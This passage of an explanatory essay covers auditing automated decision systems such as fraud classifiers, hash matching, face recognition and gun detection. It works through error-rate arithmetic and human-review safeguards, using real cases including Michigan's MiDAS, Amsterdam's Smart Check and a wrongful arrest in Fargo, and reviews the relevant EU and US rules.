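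Journalists and the public then became undeclared users of the count. Amazon's reports fell under "generative AI" in NCMEC's statistics because the scanning was part of an AI project. A researcher writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society recalls a New York Times article that gave a figure of 380,000 without explaining what it measured. NCMEC had received 67,000 AI-related reports in all of 2024. Readers could easily conclude that people were using AI to produce far more abuse images than before.

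When Bloomberg revealed where the reports came from, the Stanford researcher corrected the record and described them all as matches to known images of real victims, which is what they were supposed to be. Amazon's review later found that almost none of them were such matches. The correction, though careful, was wrong because it relied on outputs that no one had yet reviewed. The Senate committee's summary in April 2026 still counted 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, including 1.1 million from Amazon. Without the retracted ones, about 0.4 million remain.

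### Files that nobody has opened

The police could provide the missing check by opening the file, but in some parts of the United States they need a warrant to do so.

The cases depend on the "private search" doctrine. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but if a private company has already searched something, officers may generally repeat the search as long as they learn nothing significant beyond what the company learned. Courts disagree over whether a company has searched a file when only its software has examined it.

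The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021) held that Google's automated match of a suspect's email attachments was not a private search that allowed an officer to open them without a warrant. No one at Google or NCMEC had opened them before the officer did. The Second Circuit later took a similar view, adding that a match may well justify issuing a warrant. The Fourth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Lowers* in March 2026. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart*, however, held in July 2026 that Google's automated match was itself a private search, siding with the Fifth and Sixth Circuits, according to the legal blog post *CA11* (2026). The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Gasper* also allowed officers to open a video that no person at Snapchat or NCMEC had viewed.

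These systems match new files against ones already labeled rather than classifying them. A trained Google reviewer looks at an image, decides whether it shows apparent abuse and assigns it a category. Google then stores the image's hash and reports later uploads that match it. The quality of a report therefore depends on the reviewer's earlier judgment and on how close a match has to be.

The Fourth Circuit observed that the record contained no evidence of how accurate Google's reviewers were, or of whether the software ever matched two different images. The lower court had nevertheless called the matching "exceedingly reliable". Testimony in the Eleventh Circuit's case established that any change to an image changes its hash value, but in the Fourth Circuit's case a Google employee stated that the process finds "exact or very similar" images. The two courts may therefore have been ruling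 on different technologies with the same name.

A detective in the Wisconsin case testified that every such match he had seen turned out to be pornographic. His experience is evidence for the matches that Snapchat sent him, but not for Amazon's, which were wrong 99.6% of the time. The term "hash match" doesn't show what threshold was used, just as the word "fraud" in a database doesn't show how the office made its labels.

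The argument for skipping the warrant is even weaker when a classifier flags a new image. In the Eleventh Circuit's case, the officer knew that a Google employee had once looked at the same image in somebody else's account, whereas nobody has looked at any copy of a new image. None of these rulings decides whether a classifier's flag is enough to skip the warrant, but a court could accept matching and reject classification without contradicting itself.

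Requiring a warrant protects people whom software has wrongly accused, but it can also remove a human check. The Independent's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* describes a 2024 finding by Stanford researchers that court decisions had led NCMEC to stop vetting some files before passing them on. In the Fourth Circuit's case, Google's reviewer had opened 31 of 156 files. NCMEC's employee opened the same 31 but not the other 125, which needed review more because Google's reviewer had not opened them.

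Google states in each report whether someone at the company opened the file. The benefits office could usefully attach the same information to every flag, along with the score, threshold and classifier version.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Automated decisions can go unreviewed even when no machine learning is involved. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. MiDAS followed written rules rather than learning from labelled examples, though people often cite it as a failure of artificial intelligence.

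MiDAS compared the income claimants reported with the earnings their employers reported. Employers gave earnings for a whole quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. If a woman earned $6,000 in the first four weeks, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income, the system could count her as earning about $460 every week, so she would seem to have been working while she claimed benefits.

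The system then sent her a questionnaire. According to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), these questionnaires went to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and the system could automatically find that a claimant who didn't answer within ten days had committed fraud. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds. Like the imaginary manual, the system counted silence as fraud, and no reviewer checked whether the claimant had just stopped using the account.

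The agency later re-examined its decisions and in 2017 reported these results.

| How the agency made the decision | Fraud decisions reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By the system alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Around 44,000 accusations were therefore wrong, and the system made about 34,000 of them alone. The error rate was 41 points lower for cases that reached an employee, but those cases may have been different to begin with, so the gap does not measure the benefit of human review. Even with an employee involved, the error rate was a terrible 44%. Before an office relies on a reviewer, it must also find out whether a reviewer can correct a faulty output at all.

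The agency made fully automated accusations for nearly two years and stopped only after claimants had sued. The full error figures came almost four years after the launch. The technology did not require this delay. With an error rate of 85%, an official who phoned the claimants in ten random cases in the first week could have expected to find eight or nine innocent people. The accusations continued even though the system's rules were written down and anyone in the agency could have read them, which is not true of a trained model.

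### Sampling what the system does now

The test before launch shows how the classifier performed on claims from that time. To find out how it performs now, the office has to keep investigating a random sample of live claims, including claims the classifier did not flag.

Before sampling, the auditor should trace where the outputs go. The database's access logs show which programs read the "fraud" column, and the auditor can ask each program's owner what the program does with a 1. It also helps to follow about twenty individual outputs from the score to the final letter or stopped payment. Someone could have found NCMEC's routing error in days by following a handful of the new low-priority reports and seeing them arrive at a task force.

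Flagged claims are easier to audit because the sample sizes from the test before launch still apply. The auditor should mix flagged claims with unflagged ones so that the investigators can't tell which ones the system flagged.

Missed frauds are much harder to find. The classifier leaves 981,100 claims unflagged, and 1,000 of them are fraudulent, or about one in 981. A random sample of 1,000 will contain one fraud on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none. If the office finds exactly one, the number of missed frauds could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 5,500, so the classifier might be catching nearly all the fraud or only 62% of it. The office would have to investigate nearly 10,000 unflagged claims to find even ten missed frauds.

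The office can do better by sampling more heavily where missed frauds are likely. Suppose 600 missed frauds are among the 40,000 claims that scored just below the threshold. A sample of 1,000 of these claims will include about 15 frauds, so the office can estimate the group's total at between roughly 340 and 980. The other 400 missed frauds are among the 941,100 claims with low scores, where a sample of 1,000 will usually include none. Finding none would rule out only a total above about 2,800 in that group. The office should still sample the low-scoring claims, because any type of fraud that the classifier doesn't recognise at all will be among them.

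Repeating the direct test is also slow, because showing that the false positive rate is below 0.048% takes 6,240 honest claims with no false flags. An office that can investigate 200 random claims a month will need more than two and a half years, and it has to start again whenever it changes the classifier, the threshold or the benefit rules. Exposing a bad system is much quicker. If the true rate is 1%, as in the running example, there is a 95% chance that the first 300 honest claims will include at least one false flag, which fails the test. An office that can't investigate the larger sample can still learn within two months that its system is far from meeting the standard.

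The results of these random investigations are also the office's best labels, because the classifier had no part in choosing the claims. The office should store them separately from the results of the review queue and record each claim's probability of selection. It should also mark every label that came from the system's own output, so that a developer who later trains a replacement can leave those labels out.

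When the sample reveals a fault, the office has to tell everyone who received the faulty outputs, which it can do only if it kept a list of recipients. Amazon could withdraw its false reports from NCMEC because it had sent them all through one account, but it could not withdraw the headlines.

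## Deciding whether to deploy, restrict or refuse

Once the benefits office has audited its labels, tested its classifier and traced where the outputs go, someone has to decide what the classifier may be used for. They can allow some uses and refuse others.

### The choices

Automatic action, where an output takes effect before anyone reviews it, costs the least to run and needs the strongest evidence. It suits decisions whose mistakes do little harm or are easy to undo. The office could reasonably let a program renew simple claims, because a wrong renewal costs the public some money but doesn't leave anyone unable to pay the rent. To stop payments automatically, the office would need a classifier with precision well above 95% on recent claims, and its current one has a precision of 48%.

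The labels don't have to be nearly as good if the scores are used only to order the investigators' queue, provided that a place near the top doesn't by itself harm anyone.

The classifier could also decide only the claims it scores with high confidence and abstain on the rest, leaving them to officials. Suppose 4,000 of the 18,900 flagged claims have very high scores, and 3,960 of those are fraudulent. Stopping these payments automatically would prevent 3,960 frauds but hurt 40 honest people. At the office's ratio of 19 to 1, that harm counts as 760 units, far less than the 3,960 units gained by stopping the frauds. Officials would get the other 14,900 claims, of which about 34% are fraudulent.

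Letting the classifier abstain helps only if its scores are uncertain for the claims it gets wrong. It would never abstain on claimants who stop replying, because training on labels made under the manual's silence rule pushes their scores close to 1.

Relabelling and retraining make sense when the audit traces the problem to the labels and the claim files contain enough evidence for a competent official to decide the claims. The office should keep the old classifier's role restricted during this work because its errors can still harm people.

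Refusal is right when the files lack the necessary evidence, or when the office can't afford the investigations that would show how many honest people the system cuts off. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that developers can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. A silent trial, in which nobody acts on the scores, reduces that problem but can't show how officials will behave once they see the scores.

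### Human deciders also make mistakes

Refusing a classifier leaves the decisions to officials, who also make mistakes and disagree with one another. In Amsterdam, more than half of the investigations into welfare applications find no evidence of wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The caseworkers' suspicions are therefore no more precise than the invented classifier's flags. While building an algorithm, the city also collected the caseworkers' results and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

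Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. Bambauer and Zarsky raise the same question and cite research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on judges who received risk scores before sentencing. Among defendants with the same score, judges were harsher on Black defendants and more lenient with young ones. If the judges had followed the scores, they would have sent far fewer people to prison.

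This is good evidence that human judgment can add bias to a neutral score, but weaker evidence that the scores gave better sentences. Young people are more likely to reoffend, which raises their risk score, but many people think youth is a reason for mercy. A judge who departs from the score for that reason may be applying part of the standard that the score leaves out.

A second official can also correct the first one's mistakes, an advantage that a comparison of error rates misses. Suppose an official and a classifier each wrongly refuse 10% of honest claimants. If officials make their mistakes independently, a second official will wrongly refuse only 10% of the claimants the first wrongly refused, or 1% of all honest claimants. Running the classifier again on the same file gives the same answer, so all 10% are refused again. Officials lose this advantage if they all follow the same faulty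 manual.

A classifier can also repeat a mistake much faster than an official can. Michigan's unemployment system made about 34,000 wrong accusations on its own in under two years.

The case for deploying an imperfect system is sound when someone has compared the system with officials on the same claims, against the same reference standard. Pointing out that people make mistakes too is not enough, because an office that hasn't measured its officials' errors can't know whether its classifier is an improvement.

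### The arithmetic of human review

Offices often respond to doubts about a classifier by requiring a person to approve every flag. Suppose the benefits office does this for its 18,900 flagged claims, of which 9,000 are fraudulent and 9,900 honest. The reviewers are quite good. They overturn 80% of the false flags and wrongly drop only 5% of the true ones, which leaves 8,550 fraudulent claims and 1,980 honest ones. Precision is

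8,550 / (8,550 + 1,980) = 81%.

To reach 95%, the office could leave at most 450 honest people on the list (8,550 ÷ 19), so the reviewers would have to overturn about 95.5% of the false flags.

| False flags overturned | Honest claimants who lose payments | Precision | Total cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 63% | 95,500 |
| 80% | 1,980 | 81% | 39,070 |
| 95.5% | 450 | 95% | 10,000 |
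| 99% | 99 | 99% | 3,331 |

The costs use the office's ratio of 19 to 1 and include the 450 frauds that reviewers drop. Having no classifier costs 10,000 units. Using the classifier costs almost four times as much, even when reviewers overturn 80% of the false flags.

If reviewers catch 98% of the false flags in files they read properly, and approve the other files unread, they must read more than 97% of the files properly to overturn 95.5% of false flags. At two hours a file, that is full-time work for about 24 people. An office that allows ten minutes a file needs only two people, but they will catch far fewer false flags.

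Reviewers may also defer to the output, as annotators tend to when they check a model's suggestions, and those who disagree with it aren't always right. Bambauer and Zarsky cite a study of child-protection services in which staff who departed from a risk score tended to move more Black families into the high-risk group. They conclude that popular safeguards such as human appeals can reduce accuracy and equality, and that reviewers need effective training. To judge its reviewers, an office therefore has to know how often they are right when they overrule the classifier, not just how often they overrule it.

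Frequent false alarms affect reviewers too. Baltimore's city schools use Evolv weapon scanners at 27 high schools. About 30% of 14,000 morning entries trigger an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is roughly 4,200 alerts a day, nearly all for things like laptops and drink containers. The scanners detected no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in the next. A guard who waved everyone through without looking would have been right almost every time, so a good record wouldn't show that the guards were paying attention.

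The benefits office can test its reviewers by taking claims that investigators have already cleared and planting them among the flagged ones. If reviewers overturn all 65 planted flags, the office can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95.5% of false flags like these. The planted claims have to resemble the claims that the system wrongly flags, because reviewers could easily pass a test made of obvious cases.

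### The face match in Fargo

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identification to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake ID through face-recognition software, which returned a social-media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman in Tennessee, as a possible lead. A Fargo detective then compared surveillance video of the thief with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph, and Lipps became a suspect, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026).

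Police arrested her on 14 July. She spent nearly six months in custody before her lawyer produced bank records showing purchases in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, and the case against her ended on Christmas Eve. Part of her detention in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations, so the match may not account for all her time in custody.

The detective who reviewed this match compared faces, which the software had already done. Face-recognition software searches a huge collection for the pictures most like the one submitted. Suppose one woman in a million looks enough like the suspect to convince a careful detective. A collection with pictures of 100 million women will contain about 100 such women, and the software is good at finding them. The detective will see a strong resemblance whether or not the matched woman is guilty, so the review adds very little evidence.

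Fargo's detectives also wrongly assumed that West Fargo had run the surveillance photographs through the software, when it had run only the picture on the fake ID. Even a perfect match to that picture would not have shown who was standing at the bank counter.

The evidence that could settle the matter was in bank records, travel records and witness accounts. Lipps has sued the city and the detective, Ratanpal reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026), and no court has yet ruled on her allegations. Her complaint alleges that West Fargo police saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report. If that is true, West Fargo police treated the match as a lead, while Fargo police treated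 it as an identification.

The complaint also notes that policies in West Fargo and North Dakota forbid officers to rely only on a face match, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Fargo's police have since stopped using information from West Fargo's system and added oversight of face-recognition leads. A rule against relying only on a match doesn't help much if a second look at the same face counts as further evidence, so the benefits office should require its reviewers to consult something the classifier didn't have, such as an employer's payroll record or the claimant's own explanation.

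### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Reviewers can also reach the right answer and have no effect. Baltimore County's schools use software called Omnilert to search images from 7,000 cameras for guns. On 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old waiting outside Kenwood High School after football practice with a bag of Doritos.

Omnilert told The Baltimore Banner that its monitoring team looked at the image first and forwarded it because it closely resembled a gun (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*). IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* describes a lawsuit alleging that two school safety officials and a police sergeant recognised the bag and cancelled the alert within two minutes. More than ten minutes later, the principal allegedly opened the original alert and sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, who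 forwarded it. At least six police cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched Allen and three friends.

The safety officials therefore had the right answer about a quarter of an hour before the police set off. The system had sent everyone a cancellation notice, but the original alert could still be opened and passed on. The school district first said the principal didn't know about the cancellation. The lawsuit also claims the responding officers had the picture and didn't look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

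The superintendent argued that the program did what it was supposed to do, and that people have to verify what it flags (CBS News, *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). This is a fair defence of the threshold, because missing a real gun could lead to deaths and the software should therefore flag doubtful objects. But it depends on the review working. The state's inspector general for education found that 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false positives, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*.

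According to the lawsuit, this alert had a confidence rating of 90%. If such ratings are common among the alerts, they are nothing like calibrated probabilities, yet a principal who reads "90%" will reasonably believe that a gun is likely. Two researchers write in Salon that the underlying fault in both this case and Lipps's is that people treat the systems' probabilities as certainties. That explanation fits the Baltimore alert well, but in Fargo the larger mistake was counting the same resemblance twice.

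Omnilert now says "a canceled alert must stay canceled". In the benefits office, a reviewer who clears a claimant should be able to withdraw the flag from every place it has reached, and anyone who wants to reopen the case should have to give a new reason.

### Homeland Security's argument from human review

Agencies also use human review to argue that a system needs fewer safeguards. M-25-21, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, imposes extra duties on "high-impact" systems, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) says that several tools the memorandum presumes to be high-impact are not, because its staff don't fully rely on the outputs.

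Froude (2026) disputes this in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, an opinion piece. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a group critical of the administration. One example is a border surveillance tower that detects people and alerts agents. DHS says the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. More generally, Froude argues that people can't disregard an output once they have seen it, and that it becomes part of the basis for what they do next.

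DHS has a reasonable point about some errors, because an agent who arrives and finds a cow can see that the alert was wrong. That is a much better check than the one in Fargo, since the agent has evidence that the software lacked. But the agent can't review the places that produced no alert, and correctly detecting a person doesn't show that the person has done anything wrong.

Froude's broader argument goes too far, since almost any information influences the person who reads it. An output can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. Still, "we don't fully rely on it" doesn't show that a use falls outside the memorandum's definition. A decision can have more than one principal basis, so an agency could rely heavily but not fully on an output and still meet the definition. DHS could give better evidence by having some staff judge the same cases without the output and publishing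 how often the decisions differed.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government faced most of these choices with a real system. It wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. Its team spent years developing a model called Smart Check, which scored applications using 15 facts, such as assets and past benefits. The team left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It also consulted outside experts and benefit recipients.

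Smart Check's labels suited its intended use better than most. The system was meant to recommend investigations, and its labels, drawn from 3,400 earlier investigations, recorded whether past applications had been "investigation worthy". But the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists who ran their own tests with the city's help.

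The training examples also differed from ordinary applications. More than half were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on benefits. The model flagged anything that scored above 0.56. If 50% of the training examples but only 7% of real applications were worth investigating, and nothing else differed, Elkan's correction converts a score of 0.56 into a probability of about 9%. A raw score would have to be about 0.94 to correspond to a probability of 56%. The real discrepancy was probably smaller, because caseworkers will have missed some applications that were worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold in the later pilot was too low.

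The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had investigators re-examine the ones the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports also published these results for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
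|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant is more likely to be wrong. The measures conflict because the groups' labels differ. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were labelled as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. An imperfect model can't be equal on every measure when the groups differ like this, so somebody has to choose which measures to equalize. The city chose the second row, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

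Every row in the table depends on the labels being correct, and no choice of fairness measure can correct for wrong labels. If investigators were too ready to label non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, the table counts some wrongful flags as right ones, and the model was more biased than it appears.

The team then reweighted the training data. Among applicants labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for applicants labelled not worth investigating. The gap almost disappeared in testing, but reweighting only changes how much each label counts and doesn't correct any labels.

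In 2023 the city tried the new model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Several employees would examine a flagged application before anyone decided on it, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. That protected applicants from an automatic refusal, but investigators could demand bank statements and make unannounced home visits, so a flag could harm an applicant even if the investigation found nothing wrong.

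Accounts of the results conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. It also found that the bias had reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

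The pilot was probably too small to settle whether the model was biased. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 were wrongly flagged, and chance could easily produce a difference of 18 between groups of this size. Lighthouse Reports also says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left nothing to compare it with. Having caseworkers independently screen the same applications would have helped resolve both disputes.

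The official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't rule out discrimination with certainty. The pilot's manager had wanted another 12 months. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

No decision process can offer certainty, including the one the city went back to. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, observes that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, and that their process has biases too. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city had a better reason to stop than uncertainty, because the model had no benefit to weigh against its risks. If the city's own account is right, it would have learned more from a longer silent trial than from launching the model or abandoning it.

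Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised against the project, asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. The labels for that algorithm might be just as rough, but a false positive would only mean that someone gets an unnecessary letter.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act covers the quality of labels more directly than the other rules. Systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits are generally high-risk under the Act, and Article 10 requires their data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers' data practices must cover labelling and assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A label audit would supply much of what Article 10 requires, but the article sets no maximum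 error rate and doesn't specify who decides whether a disputed label is wrong.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. The article doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch, so reviewers who overturn 80% of false flags might satisfy it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately, but two officers who compared the same photographs of Lipps could easily have made the same mistake.

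Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires developers to state that level in the system's instructions. It doesn't specify what accuracy should be measured against, so a high figure may only mean that the system agrees with faulty labels.

Bambauer and Zarsky complain that the Act, at 144 pages, sets no minimum requirements and no priorities among its aims. They propose that where the law sets no rule, almost any conscientious and well-considered trade-off should count as fair enough. That standard is too generous if nobody checked the labels behind the trade-off, but it gives an office a good reason to document its choices.

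The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. An official's signature may not be enough to avoid this rule. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that officials nearly always follow. The court didn't say how much reliance is too much. It also didn't set a standard for labels,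 so the right doesn't depend on their quality.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum requires agencies with high-impact AI systems to assess the effects on people's rights, train staff, and offer appeals and a way to give feedback. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements. None of the safeguards that Froude describes sets an error rate for training labels. An agency can also avoid them all by successfully arguing that its tool isn't high-impact.

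### A decision record

Since the law leaves these gaps, the benefits office should write down its decision so that a sceptical outsider can check it. The record might look like this if the office decided to use its classifier only for the review queue.

| Entry | What the office writes | How a reviewer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The score orders the investigators' queue. Nobody may stop or delay a payment because of it. | Follow 20 flags to their outcomes and look for other users in the access logs |
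| Standard | Missing a fraud is four times as bad as wasting a review, so the threshold is 0.2. | Recalculate the threshold and ask who approved the ratio |
| Labels | A 1 records an official's suspicion. Investigation confirmed 60% of a sample. | Have new investigators judge another sample without seeing the labels |
| Test | Precision was 48% and the false positive rate 1%, on recent claims that the developer never saw. | Reopen some of the test files, including those on which investigators disagreed |
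| Comparison | Investigators found fraud in 48% of flagged claims and 1% of random ones. Their own choices have not yet been measured. | Mix claims from all three sources and compare the results |
| Rejected uses | Stopping payments automatically would hurt 9,900 honest people. Human review would need to overturn more than 95.5% of the false flags. | Repeat the arithmetic and plant cleared claims among the flags |
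| Grounds for suspension | Precision in the monthly sample falls below 20%, the benefit rules change, or another department starts using the flag. | Read the latest sample and ask who has the authority to switch the system off |

The entry on comparison admits a gap. An office that leaves such a gap blank invites readers to assume that someone did the work.

The record should also include objections from the people affected and the office's replies. In 2022 Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients and advocates wrote that screening every applicant with an algorithm was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The office can't answer that objection by testing the algorithm's accuracy. Offering appeals may not do much to build trust either. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised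 benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

A named official should sign the record and give it an expiry date, perhaps a year away. When it expires, the classifier stops ordering the queue until someone has repeated the checks and signed again.
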